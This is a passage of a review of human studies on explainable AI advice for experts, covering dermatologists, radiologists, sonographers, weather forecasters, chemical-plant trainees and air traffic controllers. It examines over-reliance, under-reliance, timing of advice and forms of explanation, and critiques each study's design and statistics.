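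Written reasons did seem to help physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. In a clinic, a physician who can tell when she is likely to be wrong could refer the patient to a dermatologist.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports the same main result for lay people as before, a gain of about 13 per cent and a loss of about 21. The experiments took place in 2024, and language models have improved greatly since. A newer model would probably be right more often, but its reasons for a wrong diagnosis might also be more convincing.

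### Seeing the AI first

Columbia DBMI also reports that the timing of the AI's suggestion mattered almost as much as who was judging the image. People, including physicians, tended to defer to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Xu and colleagues call their result "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion.

The numbers in the preprint are less clear. Some participants first decided with the AI's diagnosis on the screen, then reconsidered after it had disappeared. Others decided alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis and decided again. The two groups' final accuracy was almost the same, differing by half a point for lay people (p = 0.650) and two points for physicians (p = 0.572).

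The evidence of harm is a rise in the share of "deferential" participants, who got images right only when the AI did too. Seeing the AI first raised this share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who received written reasons. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds, none of these differences was statistically significant, and the increase for those physicians shrank to 12 points (p = 0.150).

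This measure also works poorly for physicians. A physician who ignores the AI completely will count as deferential if she happens to miss the few images that the AI missed. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5 per cent, she would get two such images wrong about 78 per cent of the time.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites a contrary finding that diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physician had a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. The two views are compatible if early advice has more influence, whether right or wrong. Early advice would then help people who tend to reject good recommendations and harm people who tend to accept bad ones.

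Neither view removes the engineer's own reason for judging first, which is to have an independent expectation to test the diagnosis against.

### Steps and lists in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues compared forms of explanation in an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each received advice from the language model GPT-4 in a different form: a brief answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

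| | Brief answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

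Step-by-step reasoning produced the only statistically significant gain over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues infer that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. This seems right in comparison with the lists, but radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a brief answer.

Part of their advantage arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of reading the steps. In a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group still did best. But the advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0 per cent with steps, 95.8 with lists and 89.6 with brief answers, differences that could be due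 to chance. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the advice could make most difference. The advantage over the other two formats was also no longer significant after they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

Hospitals have good grounds to let a model reason before it answers. Researchers don't yet know whether reading that reasoning helps radiologists catch more errors. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, whether or not they had its advice, so no group achieved complementary performance.

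The poor results for lists are more surprising, because an explanation ought to name the rival causes and give the evidence against them. One patient in the experiment was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and tumours in the liver. She had a melanoma that had begun in the eye and spread. The step-by-step explanation reached that diagnosis, partly because the long blindness suggested an old problem in the eye. The list left out melanoma and instead offered metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, sarcoma and two inflammatory diseases, with a comment on how well each fitted.

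Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of anything else. This is plausible, but the groups weren't judging the same mistakes. The lists put a wrong diagnosis first in seven of the 20 cases, while the step-by-step explanations were wrong in four, so the lists' extra errors may have been harder to spot.

The same problem could occur at a refinery. If the software lists deposits, an open bypass and low water flow as possible causes, the engineer may not think of a faulty thermometer. She could write her own list before reading the software's, although this experiment didn't test whether that would help.

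### More confidence, much the same reliance

Sonographers, who take and read ultrasound scans, normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimate it by eye instead. The participants judged 65 images first without help, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image with parts of earlier scans of other fetuses, on the principle that a fetus that looks like others at 30 weeks is probably 30 weeks old.

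Seeing the model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3, but this further improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it.

With explanations, the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant but tiny increase. Their trust in the model didn't change measurably, and if anything it fell. Their reliance on the model didn't change measurably either. They moved 65 per cent of the way from their own estimate to the model's without explanations, and 71 per cent with them.

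Nicolson and colleagues also compared each clinician's error with the model's on every image. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician relied on the model when it was closer to the truth, or didn't rely on it when it was further away. By this measure, reliance was appropriate 65.8 per cent of the time without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them. This difference could again be due to chance, though a study of ten people could miss a moderate effect.

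The clinicians also reacted very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. With explanations, one clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49 per cent of the images to agreeing on 98 per cent, while another went from 97 per cent to 69. Two agreed with it every time, with or without explanations. Some clinicians became more accurate and others less so, and their age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. However, those who afterwards said they found the explanations helpful had mostly improved.

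Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the explanations didn't match how the clinicians themselves judged age. This is an argument for explanations in the field's own terms, and experiments with dermatologists offer some support. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that such explanations raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. According to Xu and colleagues, it found no significant gain in accuracy.

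In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 per cent with plain AI advice and 82.7 per cent when the advice came with explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing domain-grounded explanations on the experts they are meant for. The result is encouraging, but the gain is small, and balanced accuracy can't show whether the dermatologists accepted more correct advice or rejected more incorrect advice.

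### Feedback on past performance

Knowing an AI's track record might help experts decide when to follow its advice. Chen and colleagues tested this with their eight radiologists, who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. An AI gave a verdict on each patient and outlined any tumour it suspected. The correct answers came from biopsies.

In the first study, the radiologists read 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's verdict and made a final decision. At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and their accuracy with its help. They had to answer a question about these results before going on. They then read 100 cases, half of them repeats, with the AI's verdict visible from the start.

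| | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 69.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Second study, after feedback | 76.0% | – | 69.6% |

In the second study, the radiologists followed the AI more often but were still 6.4 points less accurate than the AI alone. Their higher score of 69.6 per cent doesn't mean they had improved, because the new cases were different. On the 50 repeated cases, their AUROC with the AI's help was 0.711 before the feedback and 0.708 after it. Chen and colleagues changed the feedback and the order at the same time, so one change could in principle have improved the radiologists' performance while the other worsened it.

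Overall scores may be the wrong kind of feedback. A radiologist can't work out from them, or from a general warning that an AI can make mistakes, which of her disagreements with the AI she should give up. She might learn more from hearing that she had overruled the AI on ten small tumours near the edge of the gland and been wrong about eight.

Combining the radiologists' decisions worked better than giving them information. Chen and colleagues found that a majority vote of the radiologists' AI-assisted decisions was more accurate than the AI alone. The radiologists must have made somewhat different mistakes, so the majority outvoted some of them. When engineers are considering an expensive shutdown, asking a second engineer might therefore help more than another page of statistics about the software.

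### What expertise protected against

The medical students in the dermatology study are a fairer comparison for the physicians than the lay people are, because they judged the same kinds of photographs. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustments for background, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less. Both differences were statistically significant but modest.

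The deferential measure partly reflects who can diagnose a rash unaided, so it doesn't reliably show how people respond to advice. But that ability may be what protects experts from wrong advice. A physician who recognises pityriasis rosea has a reason to reject an AI's diagnosis of Lyme disease, while one who doesn't has only the AI's diagnosis and her general caution to go on. If so, an engineer's knowledge of the particular fault would protect her more than her years in the industry.

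Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. Unaided, they were right 73 per cent of the time. An AI with a built-in bias lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when it came with heatmaps as explanations, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A fall of 11.3 points would have taken the physicians in the dermatology study almost to zero. The clinicians in this study could usually make the diagnosis alone, but they still accepted wrong advice, and explanations did little to help them notice it.

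Contrary evidence is not always enough to make experts reject a wrong recommendation. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that 223 physicians kept following an AI's wrong classifications even though the outcome data contradicted them. This is worrying for any plant that expects its engineers to notice a bad recommendation just because the relevant readings are available.

Expertise also did little to stop physicians from rejecting correct advice. The radiologists reading prostate scans did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often. When shown explanations, the sonographers ignored better estimates more than twice as often as they followed worse ones. The AI was more accurate than the physicians in most of these experiments, so under-reliance probably caused more of their errors than over-reliance did.

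## Studies of forecasters and operators in simulators and live work

The physicians judged one still image at a time, and their patients' conditions didn't worsen while they decided. Forecasters and plant operators work with several screens at once, and conditions change by the minute. An operator who reads an explanation slowly may lose the chance to act on it. But she can also check it in ways the physicians couldn't, such as looking up another reading, or adjusting a valve to see whether the pressure responds as it should.

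Researchers give up some control when they study forecasters and operators in simulators or live work. In live work, they can't choose when the advice will be wrong or repeat the same storm. In a simulator, they can give every participant the same fault at the same second, but the simulated plant follows only the equations its programmers wrote, and participants know there is no physical danger. Each participant also makes a few long decisions in a day instead of 200 short ones, so chance has more influence on the results.

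### Live storms

Every spring, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration brings forecasters and researchers together to try experimental tools on each day's weather. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test at the 2022 event of whether machine learning improves forecasts of tornadoes, hail at least an inch across and winds of at least 50 knots.

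The participants already had the Warn-on-Forecast System, which runs 18 slightly different simulations of the next few hours and issues new forecasts every half hour. A storm is more likely if it appears in more of the simulations, but forecasters have to work this out from maps of many different quantities. The machine-learning guidance automated some of this work by using the simulations to estimate the probability that each predicted storm would produce each hazard.

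A forecaster could click on a storm to see an explanation. The display listed five meteorological predictors, which might include updraft speed, and marked where the storm's value for each fell within the range for past storms that had produced the same hazard. This partly meets the requirement that an explanation give a measurement's value and its normal range.

However, the display compared storms only with severe ones, and a value typical of severe storms may also be typical of harmless ones. Suppose 5 per cent of predicted storms produce large hail, and one storm's updraft falls in a range that includes 80 per cent of past hailstorms. The updraft raises the chance of large hail to only about 7 per cent if 60 per cent of harmless storms also fall in that range, but to about 30 per cent if 10 per cent do. The forecaster would see the same mark on the display in both cases, and would have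 to know from experience how common such updrafts are.

The display was also a poor guide to how the model reached a particular forecast. Flora and colleagues chose the five predictors for each hazard in advance, using several ranking methods and their own expertise. The same five appeared for every storm, whichever of two types of model made the forecast. If the model gave one storm a higher probability than its neighbour because of a predictor outside those five, the forecaster couldn't find that out by clicking.

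The experiment ran on weekdays from 2 May to 3 June. Each day, two groups in separate video calls mapped the probability of each hazard for two one-hour periods that afternoon. Each group had two forecasters from the National Weather Service and four to six other people, many of them researchers who knew severe weather well. Both groups used the Warn-on-Forecast System, but only one was supposed to use the machine-learning guidance and its explanations. Flora and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, and participants worked in both conditions during their week.

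The Weather Service forecasters did better on all three hazards with the guidance. Their scores were 20 to 25 per cent higher for hail and wind and over 50 per cent higher for tornadoes, though Flora and colleagues advise caution about the tornado figure because there were so few tornadoes. The score ignores correct forecasts of no severe weather, which are easy to make because severe weather is rare. Participants who rated the previous day's maps also gave significantly higher marks to the forecasters who had used the guidance. The other participants' averaged maps, made with the guidance, were about as good as or better than the Weather Service forecasters' maps made without it.

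Forecasters with the guidance drew a larger danger area than those without it on 3 May, and a smaller one on 26 May. On 3 May the guidance highlighted north-west Ohio, where the simulations showed only a weak signal. The forecasters with guidance included the area, and severe winds followed. Their danger area was almost ten times the size of the one drawn by the forecasters without guidance, who badly underestimated the event. On 26 May the forecasters without guidance drew an area six times larger than those with it, and the smaller area fitted the reports better.

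Some of the improvement for wind may come from the way people report storms. The model learned from human reports, and Flora and colleagues also scored the forecasts against human reports. In densely forested areas, winds below 50 knots can still bring down trees, and people may report them as severe. A model that predicts these reports would raise forecasters' scores without helping them predict winds that are actually severe.

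### More products and no more confidence

Flora and colleagues had expected forecasters with the guidance to be more confident and to need to look at fewer maps. The two groups were about equally confident, with no significant difference for any hazard. Forecasters with the guidance reported looking at significantly more products from the Warn-on-Forecast System, often 11 or more, while those without it often reported 10 or fewer.

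This is encouraging if the forecasters were checking. Flora and colleagues suggest that people looked at the other maps to find out why an unexpected area, such as north-west Ohio, was highlighted. In the scheduling study, by contrast, the nurses' managers seemed to spend less time on the plan when they had explanations. But Flora and colleagues relied on participants' own estimates and didn't record which products they opened, so the participants may just have been exploring a new tool.

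Most participants rated the explanation display at least somewhat useful, though slightly less useful than the probabilities. Some became more confident because they could see what went into the model. Others found that it added to information overload, and many hardly used it because they didn't know how it should change their maps. When asked which predictors they would rather see, participants most often chose a set selected for the particular storm over the same five every time.

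One group had both the probabilities and the explanations, and the other had neither, so the better forecasts are not evidence that the explanations worked. The probabilities alone could have produced the whole improvement, and adding the explanations could even have made the forecasts slightly worse. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group with the probabilities but no explanations. The extra maps people consulted could also account for part of the improvement, although Flora and colleagues cite earlier research that found no significant relation between the number of products viewed and the quality of the forecast.

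Flora and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the design. Both groups used the same website, and only an honour system kept one group from viewing the guidance. If anyone in that group looked at it, the difference between the groups would have appeared smaller. The forecasters had volunteered for a week of working with new technology, so they may have been more willing than most to follow the guidance. Few had more than two or three days to learn it.

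Participants wrote that they often used the guidance to adjust a forecast they had already made. When it matched their expectations and the rest of the Warn-on-Forecast System, they felt able to issue higher probabilities, and when it didn't, they became less confident. This is sensible if the sources are independent, but the machine-learning model's only information about the storm came from the Warn-on-Forecast simulations. If those simulations put a storm in the wrong county, the guidance would too. The used-car buyers were similarly reassured by two verdicts from one language model.

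### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In experiments on a simulated chemical plant, volunteers acted as control-room operators while equipment failed. The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Nitrogen flows into the storage tank to maintain the pressure as a pump draws methanol out. If the nitrogen stops and the pump keeps running, the pressure drops. Air may then enter and form a flammable mixture, or the tank may implode.

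The volunteers faced three faults. In one, the automatic pressure control failed and they had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The hardest was a failure in the cooling system that set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the volunteers had to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague in the plant fixed it.

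Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe the software that advised some of the volunteers. Its first part is an influence diagram, a network that links measurements, possible faults, actions and the cost of each outcome. The team based its probabilities on the plant's physical equations. To find a fault, the software checks whether the readings are less likely together than they would be if they had nothing to do with each other. For a nitrogen flow that is low while the controller is in automatic mode, it calculates

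$$\text{conflict} = \log \frac{P(\text{automatic}) \times P(\text{low flow})}{P(\text{automatic and low flow})}.$$

Suppose the plant is in automatic mode 95 per cent of the time, the flow is low 3 per cent of the time, and both are true 1 per cent of the time. The fraction is 2.85, so its logarithm is positive and the readings conflict. The software then adds a possible fault to the evidence. If the controller fails 1 per cent of the time, and all three things are true 0.9 per cent of the time, the fraction becomes

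$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.03 \times 0.01}{0.009} \approx 0.03.$$

The logarithm is now negative. A failed controller makes sense of the readings, so the software reports it as the fault.

An engineer could follow this reasoning, which resembles asking what would explain a surprising measurement. It works only for faults the team put in the diagram, such as a failed controller or valve. A faulty flow meter could give the same low reading, and the software would presumably diagnose a failed controller instead.

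Once it has identified the fault, the software predicts the pressure several steps ahead and recommends the action with the best expected outcome. The diagram divides each quantity into bands, so it gives only a range of settings. A neural network that learned by trial and error to bring the plant back to normal provides the exact setting. The software shows the network's number only if it falls within the diagram's range; otherwise the operator sees just the range. The physical model therefore limits what the network can recommend, even though nobody can read how the network chose its number.

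The operator saw the likely cause of the problem, a shortened procedure, and the setting to enter. Mietkiewicz and colleagues could not model the whole process for the alarm flood, so they built a smaller model for that fault alone. The experiments therefore show how people work with an adviser whose model already covers the fault they face.

### Faster, but not safer

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that most of the 92 participants were master's students in chemical engineering and a few were staff. After an hour of training, each participant dealt with all three faults. They worked under one of four conditions, with 23 people in each group. The first group had an unsorted list of alarms and procedures on paper. The second had alarms sorted by priority, and the third also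 had the procedures on a screen. The fourth had everything the third had, plus the AI adviser.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared the last two groups, using data from 47 people. On average, those with the adviser reacted and recovered sooner, set off fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But plant outcomes, which ranged from a safe state to an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

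Abbas and colleagues also report better overall performance with the adviser. This measure mostly reflects how quickly people recovered from the alarm, so it adds little to the finding that people with the adviser were faster. In a preprint of the same study, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the group without the adviser had the higher overall score. The later version doesn't explain why the result reversed, which is a reason not to rely much on either.

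The adviser helped operators least during the alarm flood, when they most needed help. Participants with the adviser followed the prescribed settings less accurately than they did with the simpler faults, and their workload rose. The learned policy kept raising and lowering its recommended cooling temperature, and a person with a mouse and dozens of alarms can't keep up with those changes as software can. A recommendation may therefore be right for the plant but impractical for the operator who has to carry it out.

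### What the operators understood

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract that the adviser increased it, but in their results the group with the adviser scored lower, both on a questionnaire after each fault and on questions during it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which operators may lose awareness as they come to depend on the software. An operator who enters the recommended nitrogen flow doesn't need to work out why the pressure is falling, so she may be slow to notice if the advice stops making sense.

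The questions asked during the fault are weak evidence for this, because the groups got different questions at different times. According to Amazu and colleagues, the researchers asked most participants at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes why an alarm had gone off and what they meant to do. They questioned people with the adviser as early as the second minute, and asked them what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear. A person can know less at minute two than at minute six for reasons unrelated to AI. The questionnaire doesn't have this problem, but it records only how aware people felt.

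Explanations may have helped some participants, since those who found the adviser's suggestions easier to understand tended to score higher on the questions about the situation. But the cause may run the other way, because someone who already understands why the tank is losing pressure will find a suggestion about nitrogen easy to follow.

None of this shows whether operators could have caught a mistake, because the researchers treated the advice as right throughout. Abbas and colleagues measured error as the gap between a participant's setting and the learned policy's setting. They had reason to trust the policy in these three situations, since it brought the plant back to normal in their simulations. But this measure would have counted an operator's rejection of a bad setting as an error. The participants were also students, and Abbas and colleagues call for further tests with real operators.

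### Two sources of guidance on one screen

Many people in the AI group did not use the adviser much. Amazu and colleagues observed that these people preferred the on-screen written procedures, and that some turned to the adviser only when they realised they had no time to go through a procedure. A few didn't notice the adviser's suggestions at first, and others skipped steps in them.

The adviser's shortened procedures covered the same material as the full ones. When participants tried to follow both, they sometimes got confused and thought the two contradicted each other. Their performance suffered, they trusted the adviser less, and they stopped using it. The refinery engineer could have the same problem if the software recommended "restore flow to E-104" and the instruction in the plant's manual was "open valve 12", even if opening valve 12 restores the flow. The technical vocabulary in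 an explanation has to match the wording on the plant's own screens and in its manuals, because otherwise an engineer may think a correct explanation is wrong.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators judge the situation first and then choose whether to see the adviser's suggestion. The experiment didn't compare this with showing the suggestion immediately, and waiting is a disadvantage when the tank is losing pressure.

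Simpler changes may be worth trying before an AI adviser. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups without AI as part of an analysis of 87 participants. During the alarm flood, people whose alarms were sorted by priority kept the reactor stable for longer and made fewer critical errors (p = 0.034) than people with an unsorted list. Sorting made little difference with the two simpler faults. Moving the procedures from paper to a screen sped up responses to the first fault but changed little else. The team ran about thirty tests on the alarm comparison alone, so one or two of its significant results could be due to chance.

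### Advice that matches a controller's habits

Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft apart, usually by at least five nautical miles, and there is often more than one safe way to do it. Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 480 knots. Aircraft B is 30 miles ahead and 30 miles to the right, flying west at the same speed and height. They will meet in just under four minutes. If A turns by an angle $\theta$ now, the closest they will come is

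$$42.4 \times \sin(\theta/2)\ \text{miles},$$

where 42.4 miles is the distance between them at the start. A turn of 20 degrees to the right takes A behind B with 7.4 miles to spare. A turn of 20 degrees to the left takes A in front of B, also with 7.4 miles to spare. A turn of 10 degrees to the right leaves only 3.7 miles, which is too close.

A controller who always sends the second aircraft behind the first may reject the safe left turn and accept the small, dangerous right turn because she judges both by how well they match her habits.

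In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested how much this kind of match matters. They recorded how each of a group of professional controllers resolved conflicts in a simulator. Later, the controllers received advice that they believed was automated. Some of it replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution. The researchers rotated and relabelled the traffic so that nobody would recognise it. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues' solutions, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them sooner.

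Qualified controllers produced both kinds of advice, so the difference in acceptance can't be explained by one adviser being a machine or being incompetent. The controllers rejected their own solutions in about a quarter of cases. Some may have changed their minds about the traffic, and others may have rejected the advice because they thought it came from a computer. Either way, a controller's acceptance on one day doesn't reliably show whether a solution is good.

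An expert's agreement can therefore look like validation when she has only recognized a familiar explanation. A refinery engineer who has always attributed a warm outlet to deposits will probably accept an explanation that points to deposits, and a survey would record that an expert had reviewed and approved the diagnosis. The forecasters who raised their probabilities when the guidance matched their expectations may have been doing the same thing. Experts tend to form habits around what has worked, so those habits do carry information, but they are least useful in unusual cases where the familiar answer is wrong.

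### Drawing the limits of a manoeuvre

A display can help controllers judge advice by something other than familiarity. Borst and other researchers in Delft developed one based on ecological interface design, which makes a system's physical constraints visible. When the controller selects an aircraft, the display draws every combination of heading and speed it could fly and shades those that would bring it too close to another aircraft. For aircraft A at its present speed, the display would shade all headings within about 13.5 degrees of north. The controller could see at once that a 10-degree right turn is inside the shaded zone and that both 20-degree turns are outside it.

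This is close to the certificate that Fok and Weld have in mind, because the controller can check the manoeuvre without knowing how the software chose it. The shading applies equally to her own solution, a colleague's and a computer's. It doesn't show which of two safe turns is better. That may depend on fuel, the weather or what the next controller expects, and she still uses her experience to judge it.

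If the system places B two miles from its true position, the display will shade the wrong headings, and faulty advice computed from the same position will appear safe. Borst and his colleagues later adapted the display to help people diagnose such faulty advice, by making it clearer which aircraft causes each shaded zone. A controller can then find errors in the data by checking whether each zone fits that aircraft's position and course on the radar screen.

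## What engineers, operators and forecasters say they need

Borst and his colleagues decided what to show controllers by working out which manoeuvres are physically safe. Researchers have also studied what prospective users want to know by interviewing forecasters, plant operators and scientists, watching them work and showing them prototypes.

### Evidence that people could check

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters, each from a different office. The forecasters had a median of 16 years' experience in the service. Before the interview, each forecaster recalled a severe storm that had been hard to forecast, then rated 20 kinds of information about new guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary. They rated each kind twice, once for learning about the guidance and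 once for using it on shift.

At least half of the forecasters rated seven kinds of information essential in both settings. They wanted to compare the guidance with observations, and to know how accurate it had been, how that compared with other guidance, and how it tends to fail. They also wanted to know its input variables, look up the inputs behind a particular output, and interact with the display. Most of this would help a forecaster check a prediction. For example, observations shown beside the guidance could reveal that a storm predicted to grow has already collapsed. Fewer than half rated feature attributions, shown as input rankings or heatmaps, essential in either setting.

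In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied a Korean model that uses radar images to predict rain up to six hours ahead. They drew three requirements from 16 online meetings with the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences and three consultations with outside experts. Forecasters wanted to know how the model performs in different types of rainfall, what led to a prediction, and the confidence level of its prediction at each place on the map.

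To meet the first need, the team built a classifier that identifies the current type of weather, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm, and displays the model's track record for that type. A track record is reliable only if it covers many cases. The model appeared to do best on inland cyclones when forecasting one hour ahead, but the team had only 24 labelled examples of them.

The model's confidence scores needed correcting before anyone could use them. For predictions six hours ahead, the scores differed from the model's accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points, and a correction reduced this gap to 0.3 points. For predictions four hours ahead, the gap was still 17 points after the correction.

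Kim and colleagues also found that the model bases each prediction on radar data from within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km/h crosses that distance in two and a half hours, so they suspect that predictions for about three hours ahead or more may be guesses. A forecaster could easily apply this limit every day without looking at a heatmap.

Plant operators often look for similar past cases. Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, in *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, observed and interviewed ten control-room operators during their shifts at two Swedish pulp mills. The mills cook wood to remove lignin and track how much is left with a measure called Kappa, usually aiming for about 30. When Kappa drifts, operators plot related readings for up to the past eight hours. If no cause stands out, they search back weeks, months or even a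 year for a similar episode to see what worked.

A research dashboard retrieves five similar past episodes in which Kappa stayed between 27 and 32, and shows how important each input was to the forecast. The five operators who tried it preferred having both kinds of explanation. However, they struggled to judge how similar the past episodes were to the current one, so they couldn't tell whether last year's remedy would work again.

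### Important inputs and causes

The pulp-mill study was part of EXPLAIN, a project that ran from 2022 to 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, also covers power generation, copper processing and circuit board inspection. Opinions of feature attribution differed between cases.

Operators at a German power station rated it the most helpful part of an anomaly-detection dashboard because it would help a colleague in the plant find the fault. They also liked seeing a signal's actual course beside its normal one, a comparison they otherwise have to make by hand.

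Feature attribution did less well in another EXPLAIN study, *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024). Eight operators from a copper plant and six from a pulp mill tried a dashboard that forecast copper recovery or Kappa. Most didn't understand the chart of important inputs at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often assumed an important input was a cause, and they were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. Recent Kappa values help predict the next one because the process changes slowly, but knowing this doesn't help an operator decide what to adjust.

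The two kinds of operator probably needed different things. Someone tracing an anomaly needs to know where to look, which an attribution can indicate, but an operator trying to bring Kappa back to 30 has to know what is making it drift.

Some operators also misread the display of past accuracy. It showed how precise earlier forecasts had been, but they took the ranges as limits within which copper recovery or Kappa should stay. Even after the researchers explained the display, operators generally didn't use it. Operators may therefore be right to ask for past performance but still not use it if the display resembles something else in the control room.

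### Information that mainly reassures

In the second part of their study, Cains and colleagues showed each forecaster one of two prototypes. One predicted severe hail, and the other predicted whether storms would be rotating supercells, organised lines or neither. Forecasters thought aloud as they read about six aspects of the prototype, such as its training data, accuracy and developers. They then said whether each made it more or less trustworthy.

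Of the 94 judgements in the paper's tables, 71 were that the information made the prototype more trustworthy, 20 that it made no difference, and three that it made the prototype less trustworthy. Two of those three came from forecasters who learned that the network had been trained on one weather simulation but was making predictions from another, which is a good reason for caution.

The prototypes may have deserved the higher ratings, but the ratings can't show whether forecasters were judging the evidence or simply felt better informed, because nobody saw equally detailed information about a bad prototype. Information about the developers raised trust for 11 of the 16 forecasters, partly because the team included people with forecasting experience. That is a fair reason to try a tool, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide whether a particular hail forecast is wrong.

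Zhang and colleagues report that explanations at the copper plant and the pulp mill could increase operators' trust by citing variables the operators considered essential, even if the model gave those variables no weight. A designer who followed this preference could produce an explanation that operators liked but that misrepresented the model's reasoning.

| What people asked for or found reassuring | Who | What it would let an expert check |
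|---|---|---|
| Observations, and the inputs behind an output | US forecasters | Whether the readings are sound and support the advice |
| Past performance in similar conditions | US and Korean forecasters | How much to doubt advice of this kind |
| Known failures and limits of use | US forecasters | Whether the system handles cases like this one badly |
| Similar past cases | Pulp-mill and power-station operators | What worked before, if the cases are really alike |
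| Variables they already rely on | Copper and pulp operators | The state of the plant, but not what the model did |
| Agreement with a familiar forecast | US forecasters | Little, unless the forecasts use different data |
| The developers' background | US forecasters | Nothing about a particular case |

### What people did

The copper and pulp operators also took part in a test of behaviour. Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, covered the model's forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Only four of the 13 operators in the reported results relied on the explanations. The others read the sensors they normally use and worked out where the process was heading. (The paper's counts for each site don't match its description of the sample, but the overall pattern is clear.)

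This result reflects poorly on the explanations but not necessarily on the operators, who had in effect made their own forecast and could then have compared it with the model's. The test also did not separate understanding the model from predicting the process, since an operator who predicts the process correctly will match any accurate forecast even without understanding the model. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including forecasts that turned out to be wrong, to separate the two.

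Four Korean forecasters tried prototypes with and without explanations and reported more trust in the versions with them. But they found the heatmaps hard to understand, and thought they were unlikely to use either the heatmaps or the confidence scores in practice, because both took effort to interpret and forecasters often have to decide quickly. The researchers had chosen their heatmap method because it reflected the model's reasoning more faithfully than the alternatives, yet the forecasters preferred a version with simpler explanations and extra weather maps. Those maps showed data the model had not used, so forecasters could check its predictions independently.

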